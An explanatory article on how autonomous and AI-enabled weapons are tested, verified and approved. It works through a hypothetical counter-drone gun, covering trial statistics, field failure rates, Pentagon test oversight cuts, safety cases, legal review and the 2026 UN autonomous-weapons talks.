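Operational tests are the main chance to validate a weapon as well as verify it, which is why *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the US watchdog group POGO, calls them especially important. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. For example, new software might classify objects slightly more accurately but take two seconds longer, leaving the operator less time to veto.

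### The rule of three

Suppose the gun has the same small probability *p* of engaging each harmless object, and each result is independent of the others. Testers show it *n* harmless objects and it engages none of them. They can work out an upper limit on *p* as follows:

- The chance of no error with one object is 1 − *p*.
- The chance of no error with *n* objects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
- The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
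- Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
- When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true error rate were above 3 ÷ *n*, at least one error would have occurred in more than 95 per cent of such trials. The chance that the gun meets the limit also depends on what people had reason to believe about it before the trial, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

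For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the testers need 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 harmless objects without an error. At the depot, 9,900 appear each year, so testing one gun there would take about three years. The testers could disconnect the trigger, leave the sensors running and record what the gun would have engaged. Ten guns at ten sites would record 30,000 objects in under four months.

A single error makes the trial much longer. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study of a cluster munition, calculated that showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials with no failures, 4,742 with one or 6,294 with two. The gun's limit is ten times as strict, so its trial needs about 30,000 objects with no errors, 47,000 with one or 63,000 with two.

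The test also rejects many guns that are good enough. A gun with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would average three errors in 30,000 objects and would pass only about 5 per cent of the time. A gun with half that error rate would pass 22 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a gun would need an error rate of about 1 in 285,000, more than 28 times better than the buyer asked for.

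A larger trial that tolerates a few errors is less likely to fail a good gun. With 100,000 objects, the testers could accept up to four errors and still be 95 per cent confident that the gun meets the limit. A gun with half the permitted error rate would then pass 44 per cent of the time. However, one gun would need ten years to encounter that many objects, so a buyer who wants an answer sooner has to use more guns, accept less confidence or find other evidence.

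### Why a second check is hard to test

Adding a second check seems to reduce the testing needed. Suppose the classifier engages at most one harmless object in 1,000, and an independent check lets through at most one in ten of those errors. Together they meet the limit of 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, the testers need about 3,000 error-free trials of the classifier and 30 of the check, instead of 30,000 of the whole gun. They can be slightly less confident in the combined result, because each of the two results has its own 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

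The 30 trials of the second check must use objects that have already fooled the classifier. If the classifier makes one error in 1,000, testers have to watch about 30,000 harmless objects to collect 30 such cases, so they save nothing. Few of the 30 would include a person, which is what the heat camera is meant to detect. Testers can instead stage the cases, for example with a heated dummy under a paraglider in haze, but they then have to judge which staged cases resemble the mistakes the classifier will make at the depot.

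Failures are often not independent in practice. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, working separately from the same specification. They ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

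In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied similar reasoning to aircraft controls, whose permitted failure rate can be as low as one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the test would take 34 years. Butler and Finelli argued that redundant software does not avoid the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

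Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If someone starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for a certain time without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. So if the gun has made no errors on 30,000 harmless objects, it has about an even chance of making none on the next 30,000. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that good engineering practice and experience with similar systems add some confidence, but not enough to show that software meets the failure rates expected of aircraft.

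The depot gun's limit is much less strict, so testing can show whether the gun meets it. But the trial of 30,000 objects does not measure injuries. Calculating an injury rate from it relies on the estimate that one wrong engagement in 100 hurts somebody, which needs its own evidence. To test the buyer's limit of one injury in 100 years directly, guns would have to operate for a combined 300 years without hurting anyone.

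### How a good trial can mislead

All these calculations assume that the objects in the trial resemble those the gun will later encounter. A distribution shift, such as the gun's move from an inland range to the coast, breaks that assumption. Suppose a fifth of the objects on the coast are gulls of a kind that never came near the range, and the gun engages one in 500 of them. The gulls alone add 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004 to the error rate, which is four times the limit, and more inland testing would not reveal the problem.

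Armed forces have measured large drops in performance of this kind. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Patrick Tucker, Defense One, 2021) gives an Air Force general's account of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program had learned from images of a single missile taken at a slant. On images of several missiles from a different sensor, looking almost straight down, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 per cent. An operator who saw only that score would not have known that the program was usually wrong.

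Weather can have a similar effect. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that soldiers in a US Army corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the Maven targeting software, which fell below 30 per cent in snow. Both results come from press reports with few details of the method, and recognition software has improved since, so they don't reliably show how accurate today's systems are. They are still good evidence that an average from one set of conditions may not hold in another.

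Simulators can contain the same kind of gap. A million simulated flights without an error show that errors are very rare with the objects in the simulator, but not how the system would respond to a real kite if nobody programmed one. Testers can check the simulator by recreating real flights in it and comparing the results. This works for familiar situations but less well for rare ones, because testers have fewer recordings of them.

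Enemies also change their behaviour after a trial. An enemy may start flying the same model of drone as the local hobby pilots. If the army retrains the gun to attack that model, the trial results no longer apply, and the gun may fire at more hobby drones.

Objects in a trial may not be independent either. Ten gulls in one flock, seen in the same light, provide less information than ten gulls seen on different days. If objects arrive in groups of *m*, then *n* objects provide about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ measures how much the members of a group share the same result, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With groups of ten and ρ = 0.5, a trial of 30,000 objects is equivalent to one of about 5,500 independent objects, which raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,800.

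Reusing the same recordings causes a related problem. If engineers correct the software after the gun makes an error, and testers then replay the recordings, the gun will probably make no errors the second time. This proves little, because the engineers have fitted the software to those recordings. A fair test needs new recordings, and the count of error-free objects starts again from zero.

### The M85: about 1 per cent on the range, 10 per cent in the field

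Cluster munitions allow an unusually direct comparison between trials and war, because unexploded bomblets stay where they fell and can be counted. These duds kill civilians long after the fighting. The M85 is an Israeli bomblet that an artillery shell scatters in groups of 49. If its impact fuse fails, a self-destruct fuse should set it off 15 seconds after it arms. Manufacturers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1 per cent became duds. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a dud rate of 0.74 per cent.

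King and colleagues compared these claims with evidence from a 2006 Norwegian range test and from three places in southern Lebanon that Israeli forces shelled that year.

| Place | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian range, lower firing charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norwegian range, higher firing charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, first site | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
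| Lebanon, second site | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, third site | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

In Lebanon, clearance teams searched the surface and the soil below. The researchers used empty shell casings and other parts to work out how many shells had opened over each site. They left out shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered the dud rates. At the third site, three such shells had left another 43 duds.

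The choice of sites had the opposite effect, because the researchers learned of a site only if somebody had found duds there. At a true failure rate of 1 per cent, about 61 per cent of shells would leave no duds, so the sample would miss many of the best results. King and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not claim to have found an average for all of Lebanon. But the bias can hardly explain the whole difference, because a 1 per cent rate would have produced one or two duds at the second site instead of 17.

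Norway's range test made the self-destruct fuse look better than it was, because the bomblets were fired onto flat, hard gravel, where the impact fuse nearly always worked. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets tested the self-destruct fuse, and it failed in nine of them. The other 95 duds had never armed, and an unarmed bomblet cannot destroy itself. The two fuses also share a detonator. Many of the faults that stopped the impact fuse therefore stopped the back-up too, which reduced the overall failure rate only from 1.38 to 1.11 per cent.

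The bomblets also failed more often when the shell was fired with a stronger charge, which makes it spin faster. The longer barrels of Israeli guns can use a charge stronger than any in the Norwegian test. Conditions in Lebanon were otherwise good for the M85, with mostly hard ground, well-kept ammunition and professional crews, so King and colleagues expected worse results in mud or thick vegetation.

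Averages can hide such differences. In a 2005 test, 2.3 per cent of British M85s failed. The British Ministry of Defence combined this with a rate of 0.74 per cent from acceptance tests and reported 1.9 per cent overall. The risk to civilians depends on the conditions where they live, and the combined figure does not give the failure rate for any one place.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release*, issued when the humanitarian group republished the study, rejects claims that anyone can make a bomblet with a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. The study gives strong reasons to distrust range results for the M85 and similar designs, but it cannot rule out a better design. We also cannot use its roughly tenfold difference between range and combat failure rates to predict how much worse the depot gun would do in the field. If the gun's error rate rose tenfold, a gun that had just met the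 limit would hurt somebody about once in ten years.

### Who checks the tests in the United States

The Department of Defense issued much of its guidance on testing military AI in 2024 and 2025. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets general policy for operational and live fire tests, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies it to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier, developmental stage, and the department added a guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Department of Defense information centre, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it.

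Someone also has to check that a trial was large and realistic enough. For major US weapons, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) does this. Congress created the office in 1983 after problems that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. It reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. An independent office is useful because a service can ignore its own bad results, as the Army did when tests showed that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles.

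On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. It estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support.

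Sources disagree about the size of the cut. Military Times reported that the office previously had 94 staff, including 82 civilians. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists civilian posts that total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the office has recovered some of them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, citing GAO's briefing slides (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

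The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Staff told the auditors that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. These staff have an interest in criticising cuts to their own office, but the Pentagon has offered little evidence against their claim. Congress had ordered a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, and Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) noted that the office had missed the deadline and still not submitted it by May 2026.

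Hegseth's concern about speed is reasonable, since soldiers can die while they wait for a better weapon. But reviewing fewer trials is a risky way to save time, particularly for rare failures, because an inadequate trial produces the same clean result as a good one. Testers can save more time by joining a project early. GAO recommended this in December 2025 as one of 13 changes to test policy. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that it had acted on none of them.

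Some of the staff also feared that the military services could use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons, to avoid certain operational and live fire tests. According to the letter, which again cites GAO, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier projects were on the oversight list in February 2026.

By the end of July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, including some that had been there for years. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Warren and Norcross replied that Congress had always intended the unclassified reports to be public. The official's worry is plausible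 for new reports but less so for old ones, which adversaries have had years to copy.

### Two drone-boat accidents in 2025

Two accidents during US Navy trials in 2025 involved the kinds of faults that testing components separately can miss. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters article published by Dawn, describes both. In one, off California in July, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a boat from a rival manufacturer struck it, flew over its deck and landed in the water. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave before riding up onto the stalled boat.

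Weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another autonomous boat when the towed boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. If so, each part might have passed when tested separately. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

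CNAS has proposed making testing more efficient by adapting safety rules to autonomous systems, partly because the risk to human life differs from that in crewed ones. In the capsizing, nobody was aboard the boat that accelerated, but a man was in the boat in front of it. Rules for such trials therefore have to protect the people who tow, launch and repair the machines.

Finding these faults in a trial was far better than finding them in a war. Other manufacturers could learn from them too, but only if they knew what had gone wrong. The Navy and both boat-builders declined to comment, and Reuters had to rely on leaked videos and unnamed sources.

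## Verifying a system and approving it for use

An error-free trial with 30,000 harmless objects gives the depot gun's buyer an upper limit on how often the software mistakes such objects for targets, but only for the version tested and the sites where testers recorded the objects. The official who decides whether soldiers may switch the gun on also needs to know that "hold" always works, that the gun cannot fire over the village, and that using it would be lawful. Engineers can prove some of this mathematically, but the official has to judge the rest from an argument that will have gaps.

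### What engineers can prove

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property in every case the proof covers, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried. It works best on small, simple parts. Suppose a separate circuit, called an interlock, passes current to the trigger only if five conditions are met: the operator has enabled the gun, "hold" is off, the commander's permission is still valid, the barrel points in a permitted direction, and the software requests a shot. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and a computer can instantly check that only the correct combination lets current through.

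The order of events also matters, so engineers can use model checking, which checks every sequence of states the interlock can reach for any in which current still flows half a second after the operator presses "hold". If there is one, it shows engineers exactly how the fault arises. Model checking could have exposed the flaw in the original button, but only if somebody had written down that "hold" must stop every engagement.

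An area limit needs some arithmetic. The village lies under an eighth of the gun's sky, a sector 45 degrees wide, and the software blocks any shot when the barrel points into that sector or within a safety margin on either side. Engineers work out the margin from the largest errors they expect:

- The sensor that measures the barrel's direction is wrong by at most 0.2 degrees.
- The barrel turns at up to 60 degrees a second, and at most 0.02 seconds pass between the measurement and the shot, so the barrel moves by at most 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 degrees.
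- Shells stray by at most 0.5 degrees.
- The total is 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.9 degrees.

With a margin of 2 degrees on each side, no shell can fly towards the village as long as these limits hold, but the no-fire sector widens from 45 to 49 degrees. If vibration loosens the sensor, its error can exceed 0.2 degrees. The proof is then still mathematically correct but no longer describes the gun. A mechanical stop is therefore worth keeping, because it works whatever the sensor reads.

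Engineers can also prove properties of real software. *seL4* (Klein and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, and it depends on the hardware working correctly.

### What nobody can yet prove about a classifier

The most useful proof would show that the gun's recognition software never mistakes a paraglider for a drone. Nobody knows how to state that requirement mathematically, because no formula identifies every possible picture of a paraglider. If engineers had such a formula, they could use it in place of the trained network.

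Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to a single recorded image, such as camera noise, will not change the software's decision. One method feeds ranges through the network instead of exact numbers. Suppose part of the network calculates a score of 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and *b* lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The highest possible score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the gun fires only at 0.9 or above, no values within those ranges can make it fire. In a network with many layers, the calculated ranges tend to widen with each layer until they are too wide to rule anything out.

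Even a successful proof of this kind gives little assurance that the software will recognise another paraglider, because banking in the wind changes the image far more than camera noise does. If the software misread the original image, the proof shows only that it will also misread slightly different versions.

Proofs can cover more when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network received five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so the researchers could specify what the network should advise when the other aircraft was far away. The networks were tiny by current standards, with 300 internal units each, but some checks still took hours.

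### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a simpler, separate program that checks the main one during use and blocks commands that break a rule. Engineers who cannot prove that the classifier is safe may still be able to prove that the monitor always blocks certain shots.

The US Air Force has a related system on its F-16 fighters. If the system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot is not reacting, it takes control and pulls up. Pulling up is nearly always safe, but the depot gun's nearest equivalent, holding fire, leaves the guards exposed if the object is a drone.

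A monitor could block any shot at an object slower than 15 metres a second unless the operator approves it. A paraglider flying at 10 metres a second would then be safe from the classifier's mistakes, as long as the operator did not repeat them. But a tailwind of 6 metres a second would put him over the limit, and wind had blown the paraglider in the original example off course. The engineers could raise the limit, but the operator would then have to judge more objects.

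Other monitors look for distribution shift, for example by counting how often the gun fires. At setting B, it should fire at about 9 objects in every 1,000, and chance will often move that count by 3 in either direction. The coastal gulls add only 0.4 wrong engagements per 1,000 objects, so this monitor would miss the increase, even though that increase alone exceeds the buyer's limit.

A monitor that compares objects with those in the trial would work better, since 200 of every 1,000 would be gulls of an unfamiliar kind. However, recognising unfamiliar objects usually requires another trained model, and nobody can prove how often that model will be wrong. An alarm is a good reason to call the testers back, but conditions may be abnormal even when the monitor raises no alarm.

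### A safety case for the depot gun

The buyer receives the proofs, trial results and monitor designs as a safety case. The 2007 edition of Defence Standard 00-56, the British Ministry of Defence's safety standard, requires "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case".

The main claim for the depot gun could be that, at the inland depot and with the current software, wrong engagements will hurt somebody at most once in 100 years. The manufacturer multiplies the yearly number of harmless objects by the gun's error rate and the share of errors that hurt somebody. Four smaller claims support the main one:

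| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gun engages at most 1 harmless object in 10,000 | A long enough trial without errors limits the rate | 30,000 objects at ten inland sites, no errors | Many objects arrived in flocks |
| At most 1 wrong engagement in 100 hurts somebody | People are rarely in the air or under the fragments | 100 simulated wrong shots, one of which hit a person | One hit is too few for a precise rate |
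| No shell can fly towards the village | The margin exceeds the sum of the errors | Proof, sensor measurements, mechanical stop | The stop may wear or bend |
| "Hold" stops the gun within half a second | The interlock cuts the current whatever the classifier does | Model checking, 1,000 timed trials | Nobody timed it with ten targets at once |

### How a reviewer would attack it

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson warned that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted analysts to look for ways it is unsafe instead. A British accident supports her warning. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had left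 about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for 30 years.

A reviewer of the depot gun could start with the flocks. Based on the earlier figures for groups of ten, the error rate could be as high as 1 in 1,800. At that rate, the gun would hurt somebody about once every 18 years.

One hit in 100 simulated shots is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true injury rate of up to about 4.7 per cent. If both rates were at their upper limits, the gun would cause 9,900 × (1 ÷ 1,800) × 0.047 = 0.26 injuries a year, or about one every four years. It is unlikely that both rates are that high, so this is not a forecast, but it shows that the evidence supports only a much weaker claim than the main one.

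The reviewer should also question the claim's wording. It covers only wrong engagements, so it leaves out wreckage from drones the gun correctly shoots down, which was the greater danger in the earlier example. It also applies only "at the inland depot", and a line in the manual may not stop a commander from moving the gun to the coast. A position sensor that kept the gun disarmed at unapproved sites would be stronger evidence.

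Finally, the reviewer should ask for the results of every trial, including abandoned ones. A gun with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of completing a trial of 30,000 objects without an error, but about a 19 per cent chance of doing so at least once in four trials. A manufacturer that reported only the error-free trial could make a chance result look like proof of a lower error rate.

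The official could still approve the gun with limits. The approval could last a year, apply to one site, and require the operator to approve shots at slow objects while the army collects more data.

### Four sets of rules

US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. Sari (2026), an international lawyer, still cites the version of 25 January 2023. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers all military AI, and its Defence Standard 00-56 covers the safety of military systems with or without AI. IEEE 7009 (2024), a standard from an international engineering association, covers how autonomous systems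 should behave when something fails.

| Rule | What it demands | Whom it binds | Who checks | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic testing, "appropriate levels of human judgment", legal review | The Department of Defense | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding | The Deputy Secretary may waive the senior review in urgent need, but not the legal review |
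| JSP 936 | Assessment of ethical, legal and safety risks throughout the system's life | The Ministry of Defence, and suppliers through contracts | Senior officers responsible for AI; higher risks go to more senior people | The ministry can vary its own policy, but not the law behind it |
| Defence Standard 00-56 | Safety management and a safety case | Contractors whose contracts include it | The ministry's project team, sometimes with an independent auditor | The contract can leave parts out |
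| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design, with ways to measure and test it | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator adopts it | Whoever the manufacturer or buyer chooses | Not needed, since it is voluntary |

None of the four sets a maximum error rate, and neither does MIL-STD-882E, the American system for ranking risks. The US directive comes closest to the depot gun's specification. It requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intends or, if it can't, to stop or ask the operator.

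Yet an American depot gun would probably be exempt from the directive's senior review, though the testing rules and legal review would still apply. The directive exempts weapons that defend a fixed site against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. It makes sense to spare familiar defensive weapons a slow procedure, but Patriot was also a defensive weapon with operators, and it shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. An operator who has six seconds to veto a shot may satisfy the exemption without adding much protection.

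The British approach requires a fuller written argument, but the Nimrod case shows that a required document can still be poor. In both countries, the ministry that wants the weapon also judges the evidence, so the reliability of that judgement depends heavily on whether the people checking the evidence can reject it without harming their careers.

### The US counter-drone memo of November 2026

A recent order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth makes it harder for officials to refuse requests to use counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a five-page memo, dated 5 November, in which he told senior officials to record any delay or denial of such a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions"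 would not delay protection against drones.

Legal reviews continue under the memo, and military organisations must send completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected copy also dropped a sentence saying that a deputy general counsel would help coordinate a "fielding review". A source confirmed that the new version was genuine, but the Pentagon did not immediately explain the change, so the deletion may be only an administrative correction.

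Hegseth's case for speed is reasonable. Drones have been appearing over American bases in growing numbers, and the guards at a depot are in danger while officials argue. Recording the danger of waiting is also good practice, because a safety case that covers only bystanders leaves out the people the gun protects. But Vincent mentions no matching record for the risk of approving a weapon too early. The task force's records would therefore show an official who sends the depot gun back for another trial as a source of risk, but not one who approves it on weak evidence. A fairer form would record both the risk of delay and the risk of early approval.

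### When an update means starting again

Approval covers a particular version of a weapon, and manufacturers often change the weapon's software. Repeating the whole verification process after each change would take months, so engineers need to know which evidence still applies to the new version.

| Change | Evidence that still applies | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New wording on the operator's screen | Classifier trial, area limit | Trials with operators |
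| Higher firing threshold | Upper limit on wrong engagements | Trials of how many hostile drones get through |
| Retrained classifier | Proofs about the interlock and area limit, if their code is the same | The full trial, with harmless and hostile objects |
| Faster motor for the barrel | Most of the classifier trial | Area limit, aim and timing |
| Move to the coast | Proof that "hold" works | Trial with local birds and aircraft, new area limit |

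If only the threshold is raised, the gun will fire at no objects it would not have fired at before, so the old trial's upper limit on wrong engagements still holds. A faster motor, however, can break the area limit. If the barrel turns at 90 degrees a second instead of 60, it moves 1.8 degrees before the shot, and the errors add up to 2.5 degrees, more than the 2-degree margin that protects the village. Conn (2025) warns of this kind of domino effect, in which an error or unexpected result in one component affects others, and notes that complexity grows with the number of components.

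After a system is changed, Directive 3000.09 requires regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check that nothing has broken. It also requires another senior review if an approved system's algorithms, missions, environments or targets change substantially, but people could disagree about what counts as substantial. If a manufacturer retrained the classifier a little each month, no single update might seem substantial, although a year of updates could produce a very different weapon.

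The buyer could keep its own recordings of 30,000 harmless objects, never show them to the manufacturer, and replay them through each new version in hours instead of months. This works only for a limited number of updates, because even a report that a version failed gives the manufacturer a hint about what the recordings contain. The test also cannot show how a new version handles objects that appeared after the recordings were made. For an urgent correction, though, it is much better than no test.

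### Legal review

Legal review of a weapon assesses whether its use would be lawful, which is a separate question from whether the safety case shows it to be safe. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

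Article 36 sets no procedure. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, recommended one in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006). Applied to the depot gun, it goes roughly like this:

1. The reviewers establish what the weapon consists of and how the army expects to use it.
2. They check whether any treaty bans or restricts it.
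3. They ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target.
4. They approve it, reject it or attach conditions, such as a ban on using it near an airfield.
5. They review it again if the manufacturer changes it significantly.

The first step is harder if the gun receives data from a network of radars. UN experts describe an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together", according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2026 EJIL: Talk! post by Sari. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sent data to a missile battery, because the battery could fire without it. Sari thinks the new wording could include sensors and software that have only a possible role in an attack, and that states might then have to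 review them too. The experts' chair said the meaning had not really changed. A broad reading would add work, but it would also cover parts whose faults can kill, such as the data link that failed before the Gettysburg shot at friendly jets.

At the third step, the reviewers need an error rate, but the law sets no maximum to compare it with. At setting A, more than half of the depot gun's engagements are wrong, and a lawyer could reasonably doubt that its users can direct it at military targets. At setting B, about one in nine is wrong, and most of these mistakes kill birds or destroy machines, which matters legally.

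Lawyers need trial results for each kind of object and site, a description of the training images, and a list of known faults, because they cannot find the error rate by inspecting the gun. The manufacturer holds most of this information. A state that buys a finished weapon from abroad is in the weakest position, since it took no part in the tests. According to the UN transcript, as the experts prepared to adopt their text, Türkiye said that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Türkiye also said that each state reviews weapons only according to its own obligations, which for Türkiye do not include Additional Protocol I. A buyer can still demand the data, but it has to do so before it signs the contract.

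States conduct their own Article 36 reviews and need not publish them, so outsiders rarely learn what evidence the lawyers considered. The reviews also assess whether a weapon's use would be lawful rather than whether the weapon is safe, so a gun that passes could still hurt bystanders ten times as often as its buyer allows.

### The UN experts' text of September 2026

The UN experts meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that also contains the landmine rules. They adopted their final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report is not binding (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

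The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the adopted text a few days later. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the text requires enough human control and judgement to comply with the law that applies in armed conflict. It also contains measures on responsibility, accountability and reducing risk at various stages of a weapon's life. For designers and testers, the most important requirement is that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A manufacturer that had tested the depot gun only inland could hardly meet this requirement for use on the coast.

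The words "can be understood" are a compromise. On 3 September the chair explained that he had changed the paragraph because an actual understanding is difficult to ensure (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Under the earlier idea, it would be a problem if a commander had never read the depot gun's test report, but now it may be enough that the report exists and a commander could understand it.

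The same draft no longer included a paragraph that, according to Austria, had covered manufacturing. The chair removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He suggested that future negotiations could return to the paragraph. Austria and Brazil both regretted its removal.

More text was removed from the draft in the last two days. On 3 September Armenia welcomed its safeguards on reliability and bias. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped the references to reliability, predictability, explainability and traceability, as well as those to design and development. It also dropped the mention of ethical considerations and now refers only to the law of war instead of all international law, which matters for accidents in peacetime.

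Even after these cuts, the text still implies testing, because a state can hardly predict a weapon's effects without it. But a state that wanted to do little testing could now point out that the experts deleted "reliability", whereas before it would have had to explain how reliable its weapon was. Traceability would also have helped investigators, by letting them follow a result back to the data and decisions that produced it.

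### The November 2026 Review Conference

The Convention's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. They gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument, so it should be ready by late 2028. According to Anews, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of one was "still open".

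Reuters reported in September that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The United States sought flexibility in the September text, including on human judgement. Russia told the other parties that existing law applies in full, that it had seen no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It thinks each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) lists Israel as a third opponent of a binding instrument.

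Support for a treaty has grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil spoke in September 2025 for 42 countries that wanted to negotiate from the experts' draft. A year later, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties. Austria argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes, and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law.

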